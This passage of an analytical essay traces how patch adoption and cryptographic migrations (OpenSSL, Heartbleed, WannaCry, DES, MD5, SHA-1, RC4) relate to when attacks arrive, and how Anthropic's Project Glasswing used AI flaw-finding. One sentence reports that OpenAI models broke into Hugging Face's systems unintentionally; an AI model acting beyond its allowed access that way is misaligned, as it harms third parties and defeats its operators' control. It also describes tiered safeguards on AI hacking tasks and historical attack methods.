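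Sixteen percent of the servers had a fix within a day. By the end of the first week the share was between 20 and 23 percent (the paper gives both figures), and after two weeks it was still under a third. It then levelled off at about 40 percent, even though all the major open-source vendors had shipped an update within two days. Administrators could also have removed the flaw by changing one line in a configuration file to switch off an obsolete version of the protocol. No more than ten of the servers appear to have had this change at any point, perhaps because over 90 percent of the vendors' advisories did not mention that only servers with the old version were at risk.

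On September 13, day 45, a worm called Slapper appeared. A worm is a program that breaks into a machine and uses it to look for others to attack. Almost 60 percent of the servers were still vulnerable. A second wave of patching began, and Rescorla projected that it would level off with 32 percent of the servers still unpatched.

The Slapper worm is direct evidence that an attack can speed up a migration. A multiplier, such as the possible doubling of pace assumed in the toy case, describes its effect badly because patching had nearly stopped by September and the worm restarted it. Nearly half of the administrators who had ignored a public warning for six weeks acted after the worm appeared.

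Rescorla infers three groups of roughly equal size. One patches when it learns of a flaw, another waits until an exploit is circulating, and the last does nothing. Those who waited had probably already heard of the flaw, since news of it spread through the same channels as news of the worm. Waiting can also be reasonable. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) describes the trade-off between installing a patch early, when it may contain bugs of its own, and installing it late, when attackers may already have exploited the flaw. OpenSSL's first fix contained such a bug, which let an outsider crash the server. The developers corrected it within ten days, but by day 27 fewer than 5 percent of the servers ran the corrected version.

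The response also depended on how many machines each owner controlled. On day 27, 71 percent of the servers at the smallest operators were vulnerable, compared with 15 percent of those at Verio, a large hosting company. Another hosting company, Alabanza, ignored the announcement, then patched everything when the worm appeared. A system with few owners can therefore migrate very quickly, or fail to migrate at all because of one decision.

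A worm can take over every vulnerable machine it reaches within days, so the loss is roughly the unpatched share on the day it arrives, as with the thief in the last section. Rescorla fitted a curve to the first wave, in which the vulnerable share after *t* days is 60 + 36*e*^(−0.11*t*) percent. On this curve, delaying a worm from day 7 to day 14 would have spared 9 percent of the servers. Delaying it from day 21 to day 45, more than three times as long, would have spared 3 percent. Rescorla similarly concludes that anyone who withholds the details of a flaw so that users can patch should publish within a month or not at all, because nearly everyone who is going to patch has done so by then.

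This evidence comes from one flaw and a fairly small sample, but other observations show the same pattern with different numbers. Rescorla cites a study of a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, in which the unpatched share levelled off nearer 20 percent, although the researchers had notified some of the owners. In *AV/FW Adoption Sudies*, a message to network operators, Donelan (2004) described a "40/40 rule" under which about 40 percent of owners patch before an exploit appears and a similar share patch afterwards, which would leave about a fifth who never patch.

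### Heartbleed and WannaCry

A worse flaw in OpenSSL, Heartbleed, became public on April 7, 2014. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which might hold passwords or the server's private key. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of popular secure websites were vulnerable at the time of disclosure. They began regular scans of the million most popular sites 48 hours later, when 11 percent of the secure ones still had the flaw. Two months after disclosure the share was about 3 percent, and it had fallen little since the first two weeks.

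Owners had good reason to hurry, because attempted attacks began less than 24 hours after Heartbleed was disclosed. The researchers found no sign of attacks before the disclosure in the network traffic they examined. Heartbleed received far more publicity than the flaw of 2002, and popular sites have better administrators than most, so the two cases are hard to compare. Weeks later, the researchers emailed the operators of some hosts that were still vulnerable. Those operators patched at a rate nearly 50 percent higher than operators who got no message, so some people who seem to ignore warnings may not have received one.

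Patching alone did not protect a site, because an attacker who had already copied the server's private key could still impersonate it. The owner also had to create a new key and obtain a new certificate. Only about 10 percent of the sites that were vulnerable at the first scan replaced their certificates within a month, and 14 percent of those kept the same private key, so the new certificate did not protect them. A scan for the software flaw would have counted nearly all of these sites as migrated.

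The 2017 worm WannaCry separates the four dates more clearly than phf does. On March 14, Microsoft patched a flaw in the file-sharing part of Windows. On April 14, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for it, and on May 12 WannaCry used that exploit to spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the exploit came from material stolen from the NSA. According to the *Washington Post*, the agency had used it for more than five years. The attack therefore reached the agency's targets years before the fix, but reached the hospitals that turned patients away in May two months after it.

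The UK's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. All the infected health service organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. The health service's IT body had told them in March and again in April to patch their systems.

| Flaw | Fix available | Automated attack in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| phf, 1996 | February or March | June | 3 to 4 months |
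| IMAP (first flaw), 1997 | March 2 | May 1 | 60 days |
| BIND, 1998 | about April 8 | early June | almost 2 months |
| OpenSSL, 2002 | July 30 | September 13 | 45 days |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | April 7 | April 8 | under a day |
| Windows file sharing, 2017 | March 14 | April 14 (exploit), May 12 (worm) | 31 and 59 days |

Heartbleed was easy to exploit, which explains part of its short gap. Slapper needed a table of memory locations for different versions of the server software, which took work to write. But phf was just as easy to exploit as Heartbleed, and attackers still took months to automate it. They were probably fewer and less organised in 1996. In each of these cases, most of the known harm came after the fix existed, so the share of owners who had installed it mattered more than when it was written.

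### Adaptation buffers

Finding and exploiting software flaws with AI is itself a capability, and the timing of its arrival affects a great many flaws at once. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time this leaves for preparation an "adaptation buffer", which she defines as the period when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI but those actors cannot yet do it. It begins when someone can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when models that have it are widely available.

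Toner expects every buffer to end because any fixed level of performance quickly becomes cheaper to match, even though the best model of the day costs more and more to train. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to withhold a fixed capability forever would become more intrusive and less effective over time.

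Developers can extend the buffer by keeping the most capable models private for a while, as they largely do already, so that openly available equivalents appear months or years later. Forecasters can start it earlier by predicting specific capabilities sooner. Toner's example is the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people with the steps towards a biological weapon. In the toy case, holding models back delays the attack, while a better forecast only warns owners earlier.

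Toner warns that this may not be enough. If AI advances very fast, society could face several new threats at once, with only a few years to deal with them. A new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. Critical infrastructure may be very hard to overhaul. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

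An adaptation buffer is the time before an attack becomes widespread, and in Rescorla's study only the first group of administrators acted that early, before Slapper. If owners still behave that way, a longer buffer mostly helps those who respond to warnings. Automatic updates have changed this for browsers and phones since 2002, because the vendor now decides for millions of users. They have helped less with factory equipment and forgotten servers.

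The buffer for AI that finds software flaws had begun by 2025 at the latest. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told the US Congress that the models of 2026 continued a trend. In 2024 an AI-based system in a government contest found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a very common database. In spring 2025 researchers at Berkeley used then-current models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects, and Google announced about 20 more that summer. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the large AI developers, so he has some interest in presenting their products as unsurprising. The dates still support the claim of a trend, and Meserole concedes that policymakers and the public may have been caught off guard.

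It is harder to say when this buffer ends. Meserole reports that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea already use advanced AI agents in their operations, and that criminals with little skill sell ransomware written by AI. He also warns about "distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. The cheaper model gains much of the stronger one's ability without its safeguards. If the developer releases it openly, anyone can use it.

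### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use such a buffer deliberately. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people (Anthropic, 2026). Through Project Glasswing, the company kept the model from the public and gave it to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could secure their software first. It wanted defenders to find flaws as long as possible before attackers had a similar capability.

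The model found flaws faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software in about a month. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October the company had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July. That total is based on the partners' reports to Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check it.

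More is public about the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. By May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said the number was low because maintainers had not had much time, some patches appear without any announcement, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Patching still lagged far behind reporting in November. Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws on its public dashboard as of November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent of those to be real. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, many of them without outside review, and maintainers had patched 629. That is 12 percent of the reported flaws, compared with 14 percent of the serious ones in May. Many of the reports were recent, which lowers the November figure.

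The most persistent critic of these figures is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 added between early September and early November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the figure of 217 to a wider audience. That figure comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, which the company updates rarely and in bulk. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patches in September, so by the dashboard's count maintainers added about 208 in the same two months.

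Even with the higher number, the backlog is growing. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates over those two months, about 57 for every patch. If maintainers kept patching at that pace and received no new reports, they would need more than three years to fix the flaws already reported to them. A maintainer's patch also only starts the migration, because users must then install it, and Anthropic notes that its count of patches does not show how many have done so.

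Some of the backlog may not need fixing. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 percent as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. In October Anthropic began offering projects an automatic scanning service that leaves them to check the reports themselves. The developers of curl, a tool that programs use to transfer data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Outside firms had not screened these reports, so the rejections don't directly contradict the 94 percent, but they show how much work unscreened reports create for the people who receive them.

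Companies that fix their own code have moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that customers of a related product used a less capable public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and explains that these companies did not have to go through volunteers. In 2002, OpenSSL's developers had a patch ready on the day of the announcement, and the delay was in getting it installed. For much open-source software, there is now also a delay before a patch is ready. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes Anthropic's plan to shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

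It is unclear whether the head start has reduced harm. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two. The number of attacks would be low if the programme got flaws fixed before attackers learned of them, but also if it found flaws nobody wanted to exploit. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many of the 442 flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used.

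### Deadlines for disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes the details after an agreed time. Anthropic follows the software industry's usual terms, which allow 90 days for a fix. If a patch comes sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after the patch before publishing, so that users have time to install it. The company has not shortened these periods for flaws that its models find.

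The 45 days fit Rescorla's data quite well, since nearly everyone who was going to patch did so within three weeks, but they fit the speed of attackers less well. Rescorla pointed out that the patch for an open-source program reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new. Withholding the details for 45 days does little good if an attacker can work them out from the patch in an afternoon. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make writing exploits much faster and cheaper still.

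The backlog of candidates waiting to be reported may matter more than the deadline. Most of the 37,966 candidates had not reached a maintainer by November, so nobody was fixing them. Other people find the same flaws in the meantime. Anthropic's ledger lists more than 1,600 entries as duplicates, and Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before the company reported them. Those finders meant no harm, but an attacker could also find a flaw before it is reported.

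Secrecy also makes the programme hard to judge. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The company answers that details would help attackers while the flaws are unpatched. As a partial remedy, its ledger lists a digest of the description of each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. The digest reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the full description appears, anyone can check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding on the day it published the digest, but not that the flaw was serious.

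Access to the capability widened in October, when Anthropic opened its stronger models, with fewer safeguards, to security teams that pass a check. It sorted the teams into three tiers according to the work they do. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for a user outside the programme, 46 for a user in the tier for defensive work, and none for a user in the tier for authorised break-in tests. Defenders' head start now depends on how well the company can tell them from attackers, and on how soon someone else releases a comparable model without such checks.

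On August 27, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter urging organisations to fix existing weaknesses in their software and make defence an immediate priority for their leaders. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories expect more numerous and more complicated AI attacks in the coming months and call the present opportunity "the defenders' window". AI companies have a commercial interest in this appeal because they sell the tools that such a campaign would use. But the danger was already real. In July, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone intending it, so a capability can evidently do damage before any attacker has it.

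The letter also asks the leading AI companies to give the defenders of critical infrastructure money and training as well as access to models. That may be the letter's most useful request for a small water utility, which probably does not write its own software and has little use for a list of new flaws, but needs someone to install the patches.

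## What the retirement of DES, MD5, SHA-1 and RC4 shows

Patching a server takes an afternoon once its owner decides to do it, but replacing a cryptographic algorithm takes many organisations years, so the date of an attack can matter more. The symmetric ciphers DES and RC4 and the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 were all widely used, and all have gone through the whole process, from the first published weakness to removal.

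| Algorithm | First public weakness | Replacement ready | First practical attack | Effective removal | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 2001 (AES), with triple DES as a stopgap | 1998 | 2005 | None well documented |
| MD5 | 1993 | 1995 (SHA-1), 2001 (SHA-2) | 2008 | 2011 | Flame, found in 2012 |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2001 (SHA-2) | 2017 | early 2017 | None known |
| RC4 in TLS | 1995, against TLS 2013 | 2008 (TLS 1.2) | 2015 | 2015 to 2016 | None known |

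An algorithm counts as removed here once a standards body withdrew it or the main browsers stopped accepting it. All four remained in use in scattered systems for years afterwards. RC4 had a worse history outside TLS, the protocol that protects web connections.

### DES: an attack before the successor

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has a 56-bit key. That allows about 72 quadrillion keys, and an attacker with enough hardware can try them all. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published an analysis of such a search in June 1977. In the foreword to a book on cracking DES, Diffie (1998) cites further studies and machine designs from 1981, 1987, 1991 and 1993. The weakness was well known, but it remained uncertain when the hardware would become cheap.

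In July 1998 EFF, a digital-rights group, showed that it had already built a machine that could find a DES key by trying possible keys. The machine cost less than $250,000 and took under a year to build. It tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours. By then it had covered about a quarter of the possible keys, so a typical search would take nearly five days. In a later contest the machine worked alongside nearly 100,000 ordinary computers and found the key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

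NIST published AES, the intended successor, in November 2001, more than three years after EFF's machine. In the toy case, this would be an attack that arrives before year 0, when owners have nothing to switch to. DES owners, however, could switch to triple DES, which encrypts each block with one key, applies decryption with a second, and encrypts again with a third. An attacker can work from both ends and meet in the middle, so three 56-bit keys give about 112 bits of security rather than 168, which is still far beyond any search machine. Banks could keep much of their existing DES equipment. NIST added triple DES to the standard in 1999, confined single DES to older systems, and withdrew single DES in 2005.

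Triple DES was a stopgap, but software kept supporting it long after AES was available. It runs about ten times slower than AES in a standard speed test, according to Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues (2018) in *Coming of Age*. It also kept DES's small blocks, which led in 2016 to an attack called Sweet32 that can recover text from very long connections. *Coming of Age* studied 319 billion TLS connections recorded at universities and research networks between 2012 and 2018. In 2018, browsers and other programs still offered triple DES in more than 69 percent of connections, although only 0.3 percent used it.

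There is no well-documented case of a thief who profited from a DES key search. One reason may be that a criminal with a quarter of a million dollars could recover only one key every few days, so the target had to be valuable enough to justify the expense. Intelligence agencies that could afford many machines had no reason to say so. DES key search became widely available much later. Wikipedia's *Deep Crack* describes an online tool from 2012 that let the public recover a DES key from MS-CHAPv2, a login protocol, in about 24 hours. That was fourteen years after EFF's machine and eleven years after AES.

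### MD5: how a collision becomes a forged signature

Ronald Rivest designed MD5 in 1991, and researchers pointed out weaknesses in its design two years later. SHA-1 was available as a replacement from 1995. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu published an MD5 collision.

The two colliding inputs looked random, so they were of little use to a forger. In 2005 Wang, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger hid colliding data in the public keys of two certificates, since public keys also look random. Everything before the colliding data had to be identical, so both certificates named the same owner. Marc Stevens removed this limit in a 2007 master's thesis with a "chosen-prefix" collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and then computes data to add to each so that the digests match.

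Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, used the method to make themselves a certification authority. An authority signs only a certificate's digest, so its signature on one certificate is also valid on any other with the same digest. The team prepared two certificates with the same digest, one for an ordinary website and one that entitled its holder to issue certificates for any website. They asked a real authority to sign the first and copied its signature onto the second.

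The authority fills in part of the certificate itself, including the time of issue and a serial number, and the team had to predict these before computing the collision. RapidSSL, the authority they chose, made both easy to predict. It issued every certificate exactly six seconds after the customer clicked the last button, and it numbered certificates in sequence. Computing the collision on a cluster of game consoles took about three days. On a Thursday the team bought a certificate to learn the current number and aimed for one about a thousand higher. On the Sunday they bought more certificates to push the counter up to their target in time. All common browsers would have trusted the result. The team dated it August 2004 so that it had already expired and anyone who stole it could do little with it.

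By then the certificate authorities had had four years' warning. The team collected about 30,000 certificates from authorities trusted by Firefox, and about 9,000 still used MD5. Although the other 70 percent had migrated, this protected nobody from the attack, because the forged authority could also impersonate websites whose own certificates used SHA-1. But RapidSSL had issued 97 percent of the MD5 certificates, and its owner, VeriSign, stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates on the day the team presented its work. One decision therefore changed a large part of the system, as with the hosting companies in Rescorla's study.

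VeriSign could close the hole without replacing the certificates already in use. A forger who has a collision attack must get someone to sign one of two prepared documents. Matching the digest of a document someone else wrote is much harder, and nobody has a practical way to do it for MD5. The risk therefore depended on how many signers had migrated, but a browser couldn't easily tell which ones had. Chrome kept accepting MD5 until December 2011, and when it stopped, security products at a number of companies and schools failed.

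The real damage came through a Microsoft licensing service, which the web's certificate authorities did not control. Flame, spying software that researchers found in 2012 on computers mainly in the Middle East, was disguised as a Windows update. The licensing service still signed certificates with MD5, and Flame's makers used a collision to turn one of these into a certificate for signing software. The forged certificate was dated February 2010, fifteen years after SHA-1 became available and fourteen months after Sotirov's team demonstrated the danger.

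Flame's makers were also ahead of the public research. The engineer Ryan Sleevi pointed out in a 2014 discussion among developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, that Flame's collision methods had been entirely unknown to the public. Dating the attack's arrival from published papers would have given the right year for MD5, but only because the published attack was already good enough.

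### SHA-1: the deadline came before the collision

In 2005 Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker could find a SHA-1 collision with fewer than the 2⁸⁰ computations it was designed to require, though the attack was still too much work for anyone to carry out. The replacement, SHA-2, had been available since 2001, but in 2008 Sotirov and colleagues judged that the move away from SHA-1 had made little progress. NIST said that SHA-1 should not be used for signatures after 2013. In February 2014, 98 percent of secure websites still used it, according to IT Security Guru's *98% of SSL enabled website still using SHA-1 based weak digital certificates* (2014). One of them was NIST's own site, with a certificate dated 2014.

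Sleevi's notice to Chromium developers gave a commercial reason why certificate authorities kept issuing SHA-1 certificates. An authority that refused would only lose customers to one that still issued them. Microsoft had announced in November 2013 that authorities in its programme must stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by 2016 and that Windows would reject them from 2017. But it had left itself room to change the plan, and the authorities did not take it seriously. The share of certificates that used SHA-1 and would still be valid after the 2016 date was rising.

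The Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (September 2014) announced a more effective scheme, in which Chrome would show a warning on any site whose SHA-1 certificate remained valid past January 1, 2017. The warning was at first a yellow triangle on the padlock, then a blank icon in place of the padlock, and from early 2015 a red cross. A site owner who bought a three-year certificate therefore felt the effect of the 2017 deadline within months. The stated aim was to move the web off SHA-1 before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack.

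The authorities objected that the dates left website operators too little time. One participant in the Chromium discussion had a better argument. To forge a certificate using a collision, a forger has to trick an authority into signing with SHA-1, so if the authorities stopped using SHA-1 in January 2016, older certificates would be harmless after that and the warnings pointless. Sleevi answered that a browser cannot know when an authority signed a certificate, because the authority writes the date on it and can write a false one.

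In October 2014 the CA/Browser Forum, the industry group that sets rules for certificate authorities, adopted the 2016 cut-off for SHA-1 certificates. Its *Ballot 118* (2014) gives only one reason, that several software makers had announced they were phasing SHA-1 out, and does not mention the attacks. WoSign, a Chinese authority, voted for the rule, but in 2016 browser makers caught it backdating SHA-1 certificates to get round the rule, a tactic Sleevi had warned about.

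Hardly any of the web moved from SHA-1 to SHA-2 for nine years, and then half of it did so in fifteen months. SHA-2 overtook SHA-1 in May 2015, according to Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using “insecure” SHA-1 algorithm* (2015). A year later, SHA-1 was down to 10 or 11 percent of certificates, as PKI Consortium's *TLS Certificates on the Web* (2016) reported. Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) reported that SHA-1's share of Firefox users' connections fell from 3.5 percent in May 2016 to 0.8 percent in October.

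Venafi, a company that sells certificate management, published much higher estimates of SHA-1 use. It estimated that 35 percent of websites still relied on SHA-1 in November 2016 (Dark Reading, *As Deadline Looms, 35 Percent of Web Sites Still Rely on SHA-1*, 2016) and about one in five the following March (The Register, *Time's up for SHA-1 hash algo*, 2017). In January 2017, Netcraft found SHA-1 in only 1.0 percent of more than 13 million certificates (PKI Consortium, 2017). Part of the difference is that Venafi gave neglected sites the same weight as busy ones. It may also have counted certificates that browsers had never trusted. Mozilla's measure of actual traffic is more informative about an attack on web users, and by that measure the migration was nearly complete.

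Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI announced the first SHA-1 collision on February 23, 2017. Chrome had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities a few weeks earlier. Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017), published the same day as the announcement, reported that Mozilla's phase-out was almost done. The attack took about 2⁶³ computations, or a year on 110 graphics processors, according to Stevens, Karpman and colleagues, whereas an MD5 collision took 30 seconds on a smartphone.

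The 2017 collision was also of the weaker kind, between two PDF files with the same beginning. In January 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, the kind Sotirov's team had needed for the forged authority. A comparable public attack on SHA-1 certificates therefore came about three years after browsers stopped accepting them.

### Did the deadlines move owners, or did the attacks?

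The 2017 collision cannot have caused the migration, which was almost over by then. Nine years after the theoretical attack of 2005, about 2 percent of website owners had moved away from SHA-1. *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* (2017) attributes much of the industry's reluctance to the belief, over eleven years, that nobody could afford to find an actual collision. Browser deadlines therefore look like the main cause of the change, though not the only one. Netcraft credits NIST's ban with starting the migration, though slowly. Heartbleed, a software flaw unrelated to SHA-1, then sped it up in 2014 by forcing the owners of around half a million certificates to replace them when many authorities were already issuing SHA-2 by default.

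The published attacks did matter to the people who set the deadlines, a few dozen specialists who controlled software that every website depended on. Chromium's engineers cited the 2008 forgery and the slow removal of MD5 as their reasons for starting early. DigiCert's *Mozilla Add SHA-1 Security Warnings* quotes Mozilla as wanting to avoid "a rapid transition should a critical attack against SHA-1 be discovered".

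An attack also helped keep the deadline in place. In October 2015, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin broke the inner function of SHA-1 with ten days of computing on 64 graphics processors (*Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, 2015). They estimated that a full collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 in rented computing time. The authorities had been relying on a 2012 forecast, quoted in *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1* (2014), that put the price at $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. The new estimate was already below the 2018 figure. Symantec had just proposed letting authorities issue SHA-1 certificates through 2016 for a few very large customers. Stevens and colleagues urged the industry to refuse, and Symantec withdrew the proposal within days.

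The same result did not bring the deadline forward. Mozilla considered rejecting all SHA-1 certificates from July 2016, six months ahead of its plan. On its mailing list, Andrews warned of chaos at large enterprises that had counted on having the whole year (Lothsahn and Andrews, 2015). Mozilla kept to early 2017. In December 2015 Cloudflare and Facebook asked for an exception of their own, as Böck (2015) reported in *CloudFlare and Facebook propose to delay SHA1 deprecation*. Prince, in *SHA-1 Deprecation*, argued for Cloudflare that people whose old phones and computers could not handle SHA-2 would lose access to encrypted sites. That harm was real, and it fell mostly on people who could not easily buy a newer device.

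Removing the last remnants of SHA-1 took another nine years, by which time SHA-2 was 25 years old. In January 2026, *Voting Period Begins* (Dickson, 2026) reported that some authorities still had valid intermediate certificates with SHA-1 signatures and proposed that they revoke these certificates by September 15. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC097* (Zacharopoulos, 2026) shows that every authority that voted was in favour.

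### RC4: a ban before the attack was cheap

RC4 turns a key into a long stream of bytes and combines them with the message. The stream should look random, but some byte values come up slightly too often in certain positions. If a browser repeatedly sends the same secret, such as a password or the cookie that keeps a user logged in, an attacker who records enough encrypted copies can use these biases to work out the secret. Bernstein, Paterson and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on TLS in 2013, but it needed an impractically large number of copies.

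The timing was awkward because security experts had been recommending RC4 as the easiest way to avoid BEAST, a 2011 attack on the main alternative. The proper replacement was a newer kind of cipher in TLS 1.2, a 2008 standard that most software still didn't support five years later. RC4 protected 60 percent of the connections that Kotzias and colleagues observed in August 2013.

Garman, Paterson and van der Merwe (2015) reported in *Attacks Only Get Better* that RC4 still protected about 30 percent of TLS traffic in March 2015. They attributed its continued use to the impracticality of existing attacks, support for old equipment and resistance to change, and they published a more efficient attack on passwords. The body that maintains the TLS standard had prohibited RC4 a month earlier. That July, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens recovered a login cookie in about 75 hours. The main browsers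 had dropped RC4 by late 2016, and by March 2018 hardly any observed connections used it.

Browsers led the retirement of SHA-1, but servers led the retirement of RC4. Kotzias and colleagues found that RC4 use began to fall almost 18 months before browsers stopped offering it. A server can choose a better cipher from the browser's list without coordinating with anyone. Switching RC4 off was harder. Cloudflare's *The Web is World-Wide, or who still needs RC4?* (2014) explains that only a tiny fraction of requests to its network needed RC4, but these came from thousands of people, so Cloudflare moved RC4 to the bottom of its cipher list rather than removing it. In May 2018, 3.4 percent of servers still chose RC4 when a scanner offered them an older browser's list that also contained much stronger ciphers.

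Criminals had exploited Wi-Fi's use of RC4 years earlier. WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption, combined RC4 with badly constructed keys, and researchers published a practical attack on it in 2001. A better standard, WPA, arrived in 2003. In 2005 thieves got into the network of the American retailer TJX through a store that still used WEP, and they stole at least 45 million card numbers. As with Flame, the attack succeeded because TJX was late to a migration that others had finished.

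### Old keys on new servers: FREAK and Logjam

In the 1990s, US law restricted the export of strong cryptography, so software makers included weakened options for foreign customers. An "export-grade" RSA or Diffie-Hellman key had 512 bits. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, and almost nobody had a reason to use these options after that, but many servers continued to accept them.

FREAK, disclosed in March 2015, is a downgrade attack. An attacker who controls part of the network between browser and server changes the browser's request for ordinary RSA into a request for export-grade RSA. The server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should refuse a key it never asked for, but several popular programs had a bug that made them accept it. The attacker then factors the key and can read the session.

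Logjam, disclosed two months later, does the same to Diffie-Hellman and needs no bug in the browser. The server signs the numbers it sends, but under the TLS rules of the time the signature didn't cover the rest of the negotiation, so the browser couldn't check that its original request had reached the server. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, showed that an attacker could also do most of the work in advance. After a week of computation on a given 512-bit prime, the attacker could break any single connection that used it in about a minute. Of the vulnerable servers, 82 percent used the same prime, so one week of work could let an attacker compromise connections to 7 percent of the million most popular websites that used encryption.

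Email was in a worse state. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) reports that between 15 and 30 percent of mail servers accepted export-grade ciphers in a scan of the entire internet. Kotzias and colleagues found that client programs, such as browsers, offered these ciphers in 28 percent of the connections recorded in 2012 and 1 percent in 2018.

Ordinary adoption figures would have shown this migration as finished, because clients and servers both supported strong cryptography and used it whenever nobody interfered. Kotzias and colleagues saw only 677 connections with export-grade ciphers in early 2018. They caution that this count can't show whether attacks occurred, because they recorded traffic close to the users, where a connection under attack by FREAK or Logjam looks normal.

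Support for SSL 3 also continued long after the first version of TLS replaced it in 1999. In 2014, the POODLE attack exploited browsers' ability to fall back to SSL 3. A year later, more than 45 percent of servers still supported it. Those servers had not migrated, even if they also supported the newest version of TLS. Disabling an old option can cause little disruption. *No Need for Black Chambers* calculated that mail operators could switch off RC4 and the old SSL versions with hardly any loss of contact with other servers.

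### Weighing the four cases

SHA-1 and MD5 are the easiest to compare because they did the same job in the same certificates. The public attack on MD5 arrived while some signers still used it, and spies exploited one of them. The comparable attack on SHA-1 arrived after browsers had moved, and nobody has found a forged web certificate that relied on it. We would expect this difference if harm depends on how much of the system has migrated. DES fits less well. The attack came three years before AES, when the harm should have been greatest, yet little harm is on record. Triple DES and the cost of cracking each key explain some of this, but with so few cases it is easy to find an explanation for an exception.

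The absence of recorded harm is also weak evidence that little harm occurred, because the attackers most able to carry out these attacks were intelligence agencies, which work in secret. Flame's forged certificate went unnoticed for about two years. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state could break a 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman prime, twice the export-grade length, and that breaking one such prime would let it eavesdrop on connections to 66 percent of VPN servers. They also found leaked NSA documents consistent with the agency having done so. If it did, it was reading traffic on a large scale for years without any sign of this in the public record.

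Another difficulty is that the dates of the attacks and the migrations are not independent. Chrome's engineers began to remove SHA-1 because they had read the papers that led to the 2017 collision. The attack came late relative to the migration partly because early results had prompted the migration. The comparison between MD5 and SHA-1 may therefore reflect the value of a warning as much as the timing of the attack.

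The warnings about all four algorithms were public and came in stages. The time from the first published doubt to a practical attack was 21 years for DES, 15 for MD5 and 12 for SHA-1. For RC4 in TLS it was only about two years, but researchers had been reporting biases in the cipher since the 1990s. Progress was uneven, however. MD5 went from worrying design flaws to a complete collision in a single announcement, and the forecast authorities relied on for SHA-1 was too optimistic.

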